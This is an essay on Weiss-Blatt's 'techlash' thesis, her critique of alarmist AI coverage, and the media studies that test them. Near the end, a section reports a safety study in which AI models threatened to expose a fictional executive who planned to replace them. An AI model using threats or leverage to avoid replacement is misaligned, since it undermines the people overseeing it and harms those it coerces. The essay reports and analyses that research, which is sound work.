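# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's "techlash" thesis and the argument about AI panic in the media

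## The book's case that technology coverage turned critical in 2017

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology. Her best-known argument starts around 2017, when, she says, news coverage of the large technology companies swung from admiration to suspicion. She argues that reporters carried the habits they formed then into their coverage of artificial intelligence, and that fear, above all the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, now dominates AI news. She attributes much of that fear to a few wealthy donors, who she says paid for much of the advocacy behind it.

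Weiss-Blatt (2021), in *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, argued that technology coverage turned critical in 2017. "Techlash", short for tech backlash, is the turn against large technology companies in the press, in politics and among their own staff. Scholars use "framing" to mean the choice of what a news story stresses, which suggests to readers how to judge the subject. For example, an accurate story about a new phone can lead with the camera or with the factory where workers assembled the phone. Two more terms are used in the later argument about AI. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and many of its donors fund work on AI risk.

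Weiss-Blatt did public relations (PR) for technology companies in Israel from 2005 to 2009, then worked as a technology reporter and deputy editor until 2017. During those years, Weiss-Blatt also wrote a doctorate on the role of technology bloggers in the flow of news. Weiss-Blatt then held a visiting fellowship at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School, mostly at the Center for Public Relations, whose director, Fred Cook, also chairs the PR firm Golin. The book reflects that setting, offering practical advice to spokespeople as well as a study of reporters.

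### The three eras

The first era runs from the early computer magazines to 2016. *Computerworld*, launched in 1967, served the industry. *PC Magazine* and *PCWorld* reached ordinary buyers in the early 1980s, and a decade later *Wired* promoted the belief that digital technology would remake politics and culture for the better. Most coverage was what Weiss-Blatt calls product journalism, which centred on launches, reviews and new features. Founders became celebrities, and in 1996 *Time* put Marc Andreessen of Netscape on its cover, seated on a throne.

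Companies also limited reporters' access. Stephen Jones, who wrote for *BusinessWeek* and *Computerworld* before joining Golin, told Weiss-Blatt that a company treated a reporter as a friend and hoped for the same in return. Nobody said so outright, but if the reporter became harshly critical of the company, access would "either go on hiatus or completely go away". Technology was also a small beat in general newspapers and broadcasts. When the Pew Research Center tallied a year of mainstream news during this era, technology made up less than 1.6 percent of it, and Apple, with its showy press events, was the company reporters covered most.

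The second era begins with Donald Trump's election in November 2016 and centres on the scandals of 2017. During COVID-19, reporters were briefly grateful for the tools that helped people cope with the outbreak, a phase the book calls a "second Honeymoon", but then the old complaints returned. Weiss-Blatt warns against treating the eras as strictly separate, because coverage changed direction more than once.

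### What Weiss-Blatt counted

Weiss-Blatt used a media-monitoring tool built at MIT and Harvard to gather 253,462 newspaper articles and blog posts from American sites. For each company, she plotted the volume of coverage over the year, found the peaks, and looked up which event had caused each one. This count identified the biggest stories but did not measure the tone of individual articles.

Weiss-Blatt then collected 130 press releases, blog posts and spokesperson statements from companies in trouble, and sorted them by the strategies that crisis-communication theory describes, such as apology, excuse and blaming someone else. Finally, she interviewed 13 technology journalists and 5 PR professionals, asking them all the same core questions so that their answers formed a kind of panel debate.

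The book uses Apple's coverage in 2012 to illustrate technology reporting before it turned critical. Coverage peaked around the new iPhone, iPad and iOS. Suicides at Foxconn, Apple's supplier, were also in the news. Weiss-Blatt (2021) had thought of them as a huge scandal, but recalled on the *Business Bookshelf Podcast* having to hunt for them in the graph, because the product stories had drawn thousands more articles and posts.

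Uber went through a series of scandals in 2017. In January it reportedly lost about 500,000 customers, who deleted the app because Uber had offered airport rides during a New York taxi strike against Trump's immigration ban. In February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment and discrimination at the company. In March news broke that Uber had used software called Greyball to show local officials a fake version of the app so that it could operate where it was illegal. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, had left by late June, and his departure stands out in Weiss-Blatt's graph of the year. London refused to renew Uber's licence in September. Facebook and Google also faced criticism that year, over Russian interference in the 2016 election and false stories after the Las Vegas shooting. USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR*, a summary of the research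 for PR practitioners, adds the anger at Facebook when video of a shooting in Cleveland appeared on its live service.

### Causes, and how the companies answered

Weiss-Blatt puts Trump's victory first among the causes of the change in coverage. Every interviewee named it, in one way or another, as the story that formed the techlash. The "first domino" was a November 2016 BuzzFeed article by Craig Silverman, which reported that in the last months of the campaign the top false election stories drew more shares, reactions and comments on Facebook than the top stories from 19 major news outlets. Revelations about Russian interference kept the subject in the news through 2017, up to the day Facebook, Google and Twitter testified before Congress. In *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash*, an article for the technology news site Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt suggested that the backlash might have been much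 smaller had Hillary Clinton won. Trump's victory led to critical coverage partly because the companies' own staff regretted what they had built and began talking to reporters.

In Weiss-Blatt's account, the election alone would not have turned coverage critical. Data breaches at Equifax, Yahoo and Uber raised alarm about privacy. Fowler's post set off a wave of similar accusations months before #MeToo. The tech companies had grown so large and rich that their size attracted scrutiny, including from politicians. Weiss-Blatt also cites pack journalism, in which newsrooms all chase the same story, and years of resentment at the companies' secrecy.

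The evidence for these causes is uneven. The peaks in coverage are evidence for the role of the breaches and the harassment cases. For the election's leading role, Weiss-Blatt relies on the interviews. The interviewees said the election was not the story they had written about most, but they called it the "underlying theme" of the rest. They may be right, but a count of peaks cannot confirm it.

The part of the book that has aged best is probably its account of what the companies said in reply. Across different firms and different scandals the statements were so alike that Weiss-Blatt wrote them up as a template:

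- The company casts itself as a victim. It had good intentions, strict policies and a record of good deeds, and then bad actors misused its platform.
- It apologises in a way that concedes little. "We deeply regret" sits beside the excuses just listed, and the statement closes with some version of "we know we need to do better".
- It lists immediate fixes and future improvements, and then adds that "our work will never be done".

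The last line puzzled Weiss-Blatt, because standard crisis advice is to promise that the problem will go away. Weiss-Blatt read the line as an admission that some problems were too complicated to solve, and granted that one could see the whole template as a natural answer to impossible demands. But the template failed, and critics replied that the companies should stop playing the victim and that their lists of fixes did not address the business model.

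### Testing the date

The data support a claim about prominence, that bad news became the biggest technology news in 2017. A peak in coverage shows only the biggest story of a company's year, and the average article may have been quite different. In Emerald Publishing's *Understanding the Techlash era*, an interview with the book's publisher, Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that failures, investigations, fines and privacy problems had made news all along but had drawn far less coverage than the products. Some of the journalists in the book also recall covering the industry critically in the 1990s.

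The book also gives less evidence of a change across years than a reader would expect from the headline number. The only coverage graph it prints for a year before 2017 is Apple's for 2012, and Apple is the one company whose coverage hardly changed. Its biggest peaks in 2017 were still product events. "Batterygate", the December discovery that Apple had been slowing down older iPhones, led to more than 60 lawsuits and a $500 million settlement, but it received far less coverage than the iPhone X. Weiss-Blatt, who studied the earlier years for her doctorate, says the major peaks in all of them were positive. But readers of the book cannot compare Facebook's coverage in 2012 with its coverage in 2017, which is the most important comparison for her thesis.

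It is also hard to tell how much of the shift came from the press and how much from events. Uber had a new scandal nearly every month of 2017, so even a press with the habits of 2012 would have had more scandals to report. Weiss-Blatt's best answer is the suicides at Foxconn, a grave story that reporters passed over at the height of product journalism. But her comparison also depends on the same suicides getting far more scrutiny today, which is plausible but a guess.

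The interviewees were insiders looking back, and people looking back tend to date a change by the most recent large event. An earlier set of interviews supports this. In 2016 Sara Watson wrote a report on technology criticism for Columbia University's Tow Center, which the Columbia Journalism Review published. It drew on 25 interviews with journalists and critics, and it already described a "critical turn". Watson's turning points were the iPhone's debut in 2007, which made technology part of everyday life, and Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013, after which reporters looked into Amazon's labour practices, Google's lobbying and biased algorithms. One former gadget blogger told Watson that being sent to the Consumer Electronics Show, once the high point of the year, had become almost a mark of shame. Weiss-Blatt's book quotes the report as background. If Watson's account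 is right, the turn began at least three years earlier than the book says.

Studies that measure tone place the turn to critical coverage even earlier. *Why So Sad?* (2017), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, examined how *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* covered technology between 1986 and 2013. It found that coverage was largely favourable in the 1980s and early 1990s and gradually became less favourable after that. According to ITIF's record of the launch event, *Is Tech Reporting Too Pessimistic About Tech?* (2017), clearly positive articles fell from 15 in 1986 (60 percent of those coded) to 4 in 2013 (16 percent).

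Those percentages imply only 25 articles for each of the two years. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the samples are too small to show when the decline began. A fall in plainly enthusiastic articles also does not by itself mean that hostile ones became more common. ITIF left out online outlets, as it acknowledged in *A More Critical Tech Press Crucial to Technological Progress* (2017), and its data end well before Trump's presidency.

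ITIF blamed the decline on advocacy groups, whose quoted claims went from 46 percent negative to 77 percent, and on newsrooms too short of money to check those claims. Reporters were unimpressed. In *Journalists too mean to tech companies*, Bennett (2017) called ITIF an industry think tank and argued that journalism exists to serve readers. At the launch of ITIF's study in February 2017, the month of Fowler's post, Ashley Gold of *Politico* denied that the technology press was uniformly sceptical and pointed to the fawning coverage that new products still received. Gold's point about product coverage fits Weiss-Blatt's picture of Apple rather well.

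Two other studies cover the disputed year. For BuzzFeed News' *Here's What The Facebook Media Backlash Really Looks Like*, the researcher Joe Hovde collected more than 87,000 articles about Facebook that four outlets published between 2006 and 2018, and scored their words from −5 to +5. In *The New York Times*, negative language rose steeply from late 2016, which largely fits Weiss-Blatt's thesis. But positive language had been declining since 2006, and words such as "crisis" and "abuse" had been frequent in *The Guardian*'s Facebook stories since 2008. The scoring is crude. "Killed" and "died" are among the most common negative words, so the scores partly reflect grim events involving Facebook, regardless of what the reporter thought of the company. "Fake" counts as −3, so any article on fake news looks hostile because of its subject.

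Lane, Overbye-Thompson and Gagrčin (2024) studied the change more carefully. They collected 14,282 political stories with social media in the headline, published by American newspapers and broadcasters between 2006 and 2021, and searched the sentences about social media for words expressing anxiety, anger or optimism and for terms related to regulation. The share of stories with anxious words rose by about 28 percentage points over the period, and the rise seems to speed up around 2016. The share with angry words rose by 15 points, while the share with optimistic words showed no significant change. Regulatory terms appeared in 14 percent of the stories in 2016 and 64 percent in 2021. Anxiety rose far less in political stories about television, so a more negative tone across political news is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lane and colleagues say they cannot tell whether journalists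 changed or the platforms did, and their sample covers only political stories.

Coverage remained critical after 2017. A column in the Taipei Times (2021) reported that news sentiment since the start of 2018 had been consistently worse for Twitter, Google and Facebook than for any other company in the S&P 500, even though their market values had at least doubled.

Together, the studies point to a slow decline in favorable coverage that began in the 1990s and a sharp drop at the end of 2016, which was steepest for the social media companies. Weiss-Blatt is right about the drop, but the coverage before it was less favorable than the book's three eras suggest. Weiss-Blatt partly agrees, and said in a remark carried by Techdirt that there had been "years and years" of build-up before the change.

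No academic journal seems to have reviewed the book, so no specialist has publicly examined its coding or sample. Weiss-Blatt lists a review from an international think tank on family and media, and endorsements from Cook, who also wrote the foreword, and the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis. Jarvis read the book as an indictment of journalists who blamed internet companies for Trump to avoid examining their own part in his rise.

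In a research proposal of October 2016, Weiss-Blatt complained that the technology press was too soft. Weiss-Blatt expected to document cheerleading, but found the opposite in the 2017 data and changed the project. Academics, Weiss-Blatt told Emerald Publishing, had been "yelling at the tech journalists" to be tougher, and in 2017 the journalists were. Part of the turn was therefore a correction that Weiss-Blatt had asked for. Weiss-Blatt later made a narrower objection, that some of the new coverage treated technology as a force that drives society in bad directions whatever people do with it, and that such exaggeration made the companies' real failings easier to dismiss. By 2022 Weiss-Blatt was speaking of a "Techlash filter", a layer of criticism that reporters would now add to stories about any new technology, and expected it to stay.

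## How Weiss-Blatt extends the argument to AI coverage

Weiss-Blatt first used the idea of the Techlash filter to criticise coverage of social media. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy* (2022) had made the case against the platforms in *The Atlantic*. Weiss-Blatt's reply in The Daily Beast, *Don't Be So Certain That Social Media Is Undermining Democracy*, argued that researchers still disagreed about echo chambers, fake news and algorithmic radicalisation, while headlines presented the harm as settled. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the Techlash filter makes technology look scarier, much as Instagram's filters make people look prettier, through metaphors such as "Doomsday Machine" for Facebook. Weiss-Blatt granted that the pressure had made companies think harder about safeguards.

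By March 2023 Weiss-Blatt was applying the filter to AI. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?*, a guide for readers, traces headlines escalating from a "war" between artists and machines, to "Will AI generators kill the artist?", to "AI could kill Everyone". In her account, the press was already suspicious when it turned to AI. Campaigners who had made their names attacking social media brought it new warnings, the industry's boasts made those warnings easier to believe, and outlets competed for the most alarming headline.

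### From The Social Dilemma to The AI Dilemma

Weiss-Blatt's main example of a campaigner who moved from social media to AI is Tristan Harris, who worked on design ethics at Google and then co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris was the leading figure in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. In March 2023, he and fellow co-founder Aza Raskin gave invited leaders a lecture called "The AI Dilemma", which opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The video appeared on YouTube in April.

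In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt compared the film with the lecture. In the film, actors in a control room play the algorithms that steer a user. In the lecture, language models become "Gollem-class AIs", after the golem of Jewish folklore, a creature made from lifeless matter. Weiss-Blatt argued that both portray the technology as having godlike power over people and blame it alone for harms that have many causes. Harris also connected social media to AI in a *New York Times* article with Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which described social media as the "first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the passage.

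Other critics of social media made the same move. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) names Harari, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and Roger McNamee, who wrote a book against Facebook. All three, along with Harris, signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But the article describes these critics as latecomers who changed their message because AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy were already drawing more attention. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, four years before Facebook existed. The social media critics brought existing warnings about AI to a wider audience.

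### Hype, fear and the events of 2023

In *Generative AI Isn't Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster*, published in The Daily Beast, Weiss-Blatt described two reactions to the new chatbots and image generators. Both hype and "criti-hype" treat the technology as astonishing, but hype holds that it will improve our lives and criti-hype that it will ruin them. An inflated claim about what AI can do therefore helps both. Her example is Google's statement that one of its programs had picked up Bengali without being trained on it. The training data had in fact included Bengali, but the story helped people present AI as a marvel or as out of control.

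Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* begins its chronology of the panic in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told reporters that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Much of the press was sceptical of his claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the first debates were about copyright and students who might use it to cheat.

The tone changed in February 2023, after Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that companies normally fix such a bug and apologise to the customer, but that this one had become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. The *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, put "Attack of the psycho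 chatbot" on its front page.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the open letter that Harris and the others signed. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was too weak and wrote in *TIME* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A second open letter, from the Center for AI Safety, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *TIME*'s cover of 12 June read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted.

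Weiss-Blatt attributes the escalation partly to competition, quoting the Center for Data Innovation's remark that once the media notice a panic, "it becomes a game of one-upmanship". There is some evidence that alarming articles attracted readers. Weiss-Blatt reported in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that a *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios. An essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. These are a handful of successes, and nobody has collected the alarming articles that flopped. They also suggest a motive, attracting readers, that editors had long before 2017.

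### Ten frames and "AI realism"

To help readers sort the headlines, Weiss-Blatt borrowed ten frames from *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022), a study of how American newspapers covered AI and automation. Weiss-Blatt ordered the frames from most favourable to most hostile and matched each with recent headlines.

| Frame | What the story stresses | Weiss-Blatt's example |
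|---|---|---|
| Gate to Heaven | AI as the way to a utopia | "5 Unexpected ways AI can save the world" |
| Helping Hand | AI as an assistant that frees people for better work | "How generative AI will help power your presentation in 2023" |
| Social Progress and Economic Development | Better lives, investment, growth | "How generative AI will supercharge productivity" |
| Public Accountability and Governance | Who controls AI and who answers for it | "The EU wants to regulate your favorite AI tools" |
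| Scientific Uncertainty | What nobody yet understands | "Asking Bing's AI whether it's sentient apparently causes it to totally freak out" |
| Ethics | Right and wrong | "How companies can practice ethical AI" |
| Conflict | Who is winning the race | "How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race" |
| Shortcoming | Flaws that people must watch for | "The hilarious & horrifying hallucinations of AI" |
| Kasparov Syndrome | AI outdoes people and takes their jobs | "ChatGPT may be coming for our jobs" |
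| Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box | Loss of control, catastrophe | "Is this the start of an AI Takeover?" |

In a comment under the article, Weiss-Blatt advised readers to pay attention to the eight frames in the middle and to ignore or criticise the two at the ends. Weiss-Blatt also wrote that the most common frames in past studies were Helping Hand, Social Progress and Frankenstein's Monster, and that this was unsurprising because "the media is drawn to extreme depictions". But only Frankenstein's Monster is at an end of Weiss-Blatt's scale, and the other two are among the eight frames recommended to readers.

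Weiss-Blatt calls the remedy "AI realism", which means covering what AI can and cannot do without promising paradise or predicting apocalypse. It still treats AI as capable of harm. In November 2022, Weiss-Blatt had warned about deepfakes and sexual images made with AI tools and asked for guardrails. Techdirt's *A Guide For Tech Journalists* (2022) had earlier given similar advice, telling reporters to cut exaggerated praise and criticism, seek diverse perspectives, and admit when nobody knows how things will turn out.

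The later Freethink article advises reporters to avoid describing AI in human terms, to move beyond the choice between utopia and apocalypse, and to give more space to balanced voices with evidence. It also advises them to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work whenever a story raises fears of uncontrolled AI. Those are good questions, but they apply equally to a company that promises to cure cancer. Weiss-Blatt says the article concentrates on the dystopian story because that story currently has more effect on policy. Even so, the 2022 guide was more even-handed, and its advice to admit ignorance is hard to reconcile with calling extinction an "imaginary" threat.

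### Did the techlash cause it?

Weiss-Blatt provides some of the best evidence against a causal link between the techlash and AI coverage. In a December 2022 article for The Daily Beast, she called the excitement over generative AI "simply a rehash of previous AI hype cycles". If the press had already alternated between predicting utopia and predicting disaster in those cycles, its conflict with Facebook is not needed to explain why it did so again.

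The ten frames support the same conclusion. Cools and colleagues drew them from articles that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published between 1985 and 2020. Most of that period came before the techlash, and the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic. Skidelsky (2023), in *FrankenTech*, traces the fear of machines with human-like intelligence back to Mary Shelley's novel of 1818. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, collect newspaper stories that blamed cheap novels for suicides in the nineteenth century and jazz records for murder in the 1920s. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF and opposed new rules for generative AI, so they had a reason to look for unfounded panics. Even so, the stories are hard to reconcile with the idea that reporters began to panic about inventions in 2017.

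The timing also fits the argument poorly. If the press had been suspicious of tech by default since 2017, Lemoine's claim in June 2022 was an ideal chance to show it, but the press mostly doubted him. Extinction became a major news topic only after a chatbot had behaved strangely with a reporter and well-known people had signed two letters. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the second. A friendly press would put a warning of human extinction from a technology's own builders on the front page, just as a hostile one would.

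Weiss-Blatt also asked prominent AI journalists why the alarm over AI was so much more extreme than the alarm over social media. In the answers Freethink published, Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* said that AI might have agency of its own, whereas social media was "still just people being people". Karen Hao, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, thought that "its implications are more extreme, so it generates more extreme sentiment", and said the long-term worries grew out of real short-term ones. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* pointed to a lifetime of films in which AI takes over. None of them mentioned lessons from covering Facebook, though people don't always know where their habits come from.

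A weaker claim is still defensible. Some of the same campaigners appeared in both rounds of criticism and used similar rhetoric, and the press, embarrassed by its earlier admiration for technology companies, was probably quicker to publish warnings about their next product. Weiss-Blatt argues from examples, which are enough to show a resemblance. Showing more would require comparing reporters who had covered the scandals of 2017 with colleagues who had not, or AI stories in the same newspapers before and after that year.

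### "Half of AI researchers"

Weiss-Blatt's case also depends on showing that particular alarming claims are false, and her best-known fact-check concerns a survey. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, contacted 4,271 researchers connected with two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17 percent, replied. Harris and Raskin cited the results three times in "The AI Dilemma", saying that half of more than 700 top researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. The *New York Times* article compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it give it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

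Weiss-Blatt checked the anonymised data and found that far fewer people had answered the relevant questions. The 149 people who answered one question gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 162 who answered the other gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had pointed out that only 81 people gave a figure of 10 percent or more. Weiss-Blatt wrote that it was "quite a stretch" to present the answers of 81 people as the view of half of all AI researchers.

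But 81 is exactly half of 162. The groups were small because AI Impacts put each of these questions to a random subset of the respondents, which is a common way to shorten a long questionnaire. Weiss-Blatt's article acknowledges that only a small share "were asked", but then treats the low numbers as a flaw. The Daily Beast makes a bigger mistake when it says that only 3 percent of the researchers contacted "answered the question at all", as if the rest had seen it and declined. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is imprecise but still a fair guide to how all 738 would have answered.

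The fact-check refutes the claim as Harris put it. More than 700 people did not answer the question, the respondents had written research papers but mostly had not built the systems in the news, and five out of six people contacted never replied. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the result overstates the worry in the field. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The median was 10 percent for extinction through loss of control but only 5 percent for the broader question about AI causing extinction, which includes loss of control. People with settled estimates would not answer like that. When an interviewer asked Grace whether results so sensitive to wording deserved attention, Grace replied that they could be "very noisy" and still be decent evidence when averaged, which did not persuade Weiss-Blatt.

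Harris seems to have known about the weakness weeks before the article with the plane appeared. According to The Daily Beast, the reporter Kara Swisher told him after the presentation that the figure came from one question with around 150 responses, and he answered, "Don't trust one survey."

A second survey has since made the small sample much less of an issue. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the medians were again 5 or 10 percent. Most respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, a finding that rarely made the headlines. The response rate was about 15 percent, no better than before, and wording still mattered enormously.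 Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation.

Weiss-Blatt told *IEEE Spectrum* that news reports on the AI Impacts survey should mention that effective altruists worried about existential risk funded, phrased and analysed it. That is reasonable, but it does not invalidate the answers. The phrase "half of AI researchers" was too strong in 2023. A fairer claim is that a large minority of the researchers who reply to such surveys, and about half on some wordings, put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The surveys measure opinion in the field and cannot show whether that opinion is right.

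### The AI Doc and the blackmail experiment

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in cinemas in March 2026. Roher, about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and company heads what AI will do to the world. Harris's "AI Dilemma" lecture persuaded the producers to make AI their next subject. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Weiss-Blatt complained that the film gave Yudkowsky the same standing as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and left frightening claims unchallenged.

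One of those claims was about an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Weiss-Blatt calls this misleading. The researchers had put the model under strong pressure, tried hundreds of prompts, and made sure blackmail would be the default result.

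Anthropic's report, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), disclosed much of this. The researchers gave the model a goal and control of the email account at a fictional company. From the messages, the model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately left the model few other options, that placing the important facts so close together may have made blackmail more likely, and that it knew of no such case in real use. Claude resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was probably in a test.

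Weiss-Blatt is right about the film. A viewer who hears only Ladish's answer will picture an assistant that turned to blackmail during ordinary office work. But his answer is narrowly true, because nobody had trained or instructed Claude to blackmail anyone. And the hundreds of prompts account for less of the result than Weiss-Blatt suggests. Anthropic ran the same scenario on models from other companies, and several blackmailed the executive about as often, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 96 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. Searching through many prompts is a sensible way to learn whether a model can fail badly, but it cannot show how often the failure would happen outside the laboratory.

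## What independent studies show about AI news and public opinion

*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, disputes Weiss-Blatt's claim that fear dominates AI news. Nielsen credited Weiss-Blatt with documenting a real tendency, in some quarters, to lead with the threat of extinction. But Nielsen argued that research on AI news as a whole finds nearly the opposite, with industry leading coverage that is "generally positive, even uncritical". Nielsen wrote that many technologists complain in private about relentless stories on "killer robots", but that the studies give these complaints little support.

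### Who leads the coverage

At the Reuters Institute in 2018, J. Scott Brennen led the British study behind the essay. Nearly 60 percent of the articles Brennen's team examined were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources cited in the articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In a companion analysis, the team argued that British coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem.

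This fits poorly with the Techlash filter. The 2018 coverage that Brennen's team described was very like product journalism, a year after Weiss-Blatt says the press turned against technology. Her data came from American sites, so British papers may have lagged behind. But if the filter took hold in 2017, AI coverage in 2018 should have shown some sign of it.

The Canadian evidence is similar. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues examined Canadian AI coverage from 2012 to 2021. According to Nielsen's summary, they found that technology news "tends to be techno-optimistic", that outlets treated AI more as a business story than as a scientific one, and that established media gave space to very few critics. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) connected this pattern to government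 policy. Ottawa launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and has committed more than $1 billion of public money to AI, which its supporters promote as a key resource for the economy.

Vergeer (2020) found that Dutch newspapers also relied on the industry, with technology companies, scientific institutions and carmakers as their main sources. Weili Wang and colleagues compared AI debates in Britain, China and India between 2011 and 2022 and found that they followed each country's own priorities, hopes and fears. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, most of which reported a steep rise in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

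*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covers the longest period of these studies, used crowdsourced ratings and language-processing software to analyse *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to June 2016. Optimistic coverage consistently outweighed pessimistic coverage, according to the summary in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of opinion in eight countries.

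Almost all of this research predates ChatGPT, as Nielsen acknowledged, so it cannot refute a claim about 2023. It does undermine the idea that the press was already hostile to AI when the chatbots arrived.

Coverage can be both uncritical and alarming. A reporter who takes companies' promises at face value will probably take their warnings at face value too. A story about the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of three AI companies signed, would have counted as industry-led for Brennen and as panic for Weiss-Blatt. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon says that journalists still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* adds that some of the industry's most prominent voices had told the public their product would put most people out of work,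 and that reporters have to ask about such remarks. Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt may have observed the same habit in different stories.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

The studies of generative AI coverage give Weiss-Blatt more support. In an article for Freethink, she cites a May 2023 Columbia University study which found that the first wave of ChatGPT coverage relied on extreme depictions, both utopian and dystopian. She concluded that the public was getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story". Early research on British headlines also found that they alternated between presenting AI as a solution to society's problems and warning of imminent danger. Nielsen conceded that this was perhaps closer to Weiss-Blatt's concerns. But both studies found extremes in each direction, so they don't show that fear dominated the coverage.

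The best evidence for rising alarm comes from Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), which built an "AI anxiety index" and applied it to European and American newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), coverage grew and became more negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo define AI anxiety as the unease that comes from portraying AI as a sort of alien, opaque and independent of the people who make it. Their index is much closer to Weiss-Blatt's complaint than a count of negative words would be, although a headline can make AI sound autonomous without suggesting that anyone will die.

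*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026), a more recent study of full articles, reached a contrasting result. It coded 208 articles published in a single year by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and found a mostly cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. This fits Nielsen's worry about industry sources, but the coverage overall was less hyped than Nielsen's essay would suggest and less apocalyptic than Weiss-Blatt's articles would.

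*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, also found that neither label fitted the three newspapers it examined. It describes a recurring message of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI is certain to change society but nobody knows how, and governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the outcome.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. The British work and the anxiety index were both based on headlines, which editors write to attract readers. Brennen and Vicsek looked at whole articles, which have room for qualification. Weiss-Blatt also relied on headlines for her guide to the ten frames, so she drew on the most dramatic part of the news.

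Brennen's figures also cover the subjects and sources of articles, not their tone. An article about a product launch, or one that quotes an executive, can still be gloomy or frightening. Measures of tone have the same weakness as the scores for Facebook's coverage, because they count an article about a biased hiring algorithm as negative even though Weiss-Blatt would presumably welcome it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that studies of AI news mostly map its themes or overall sentiment and rarely examine risks explicitly. None of the results above gives the share of AI stories that are about extinction, which is the number most needed to assess Weiss-Blatt's claim.

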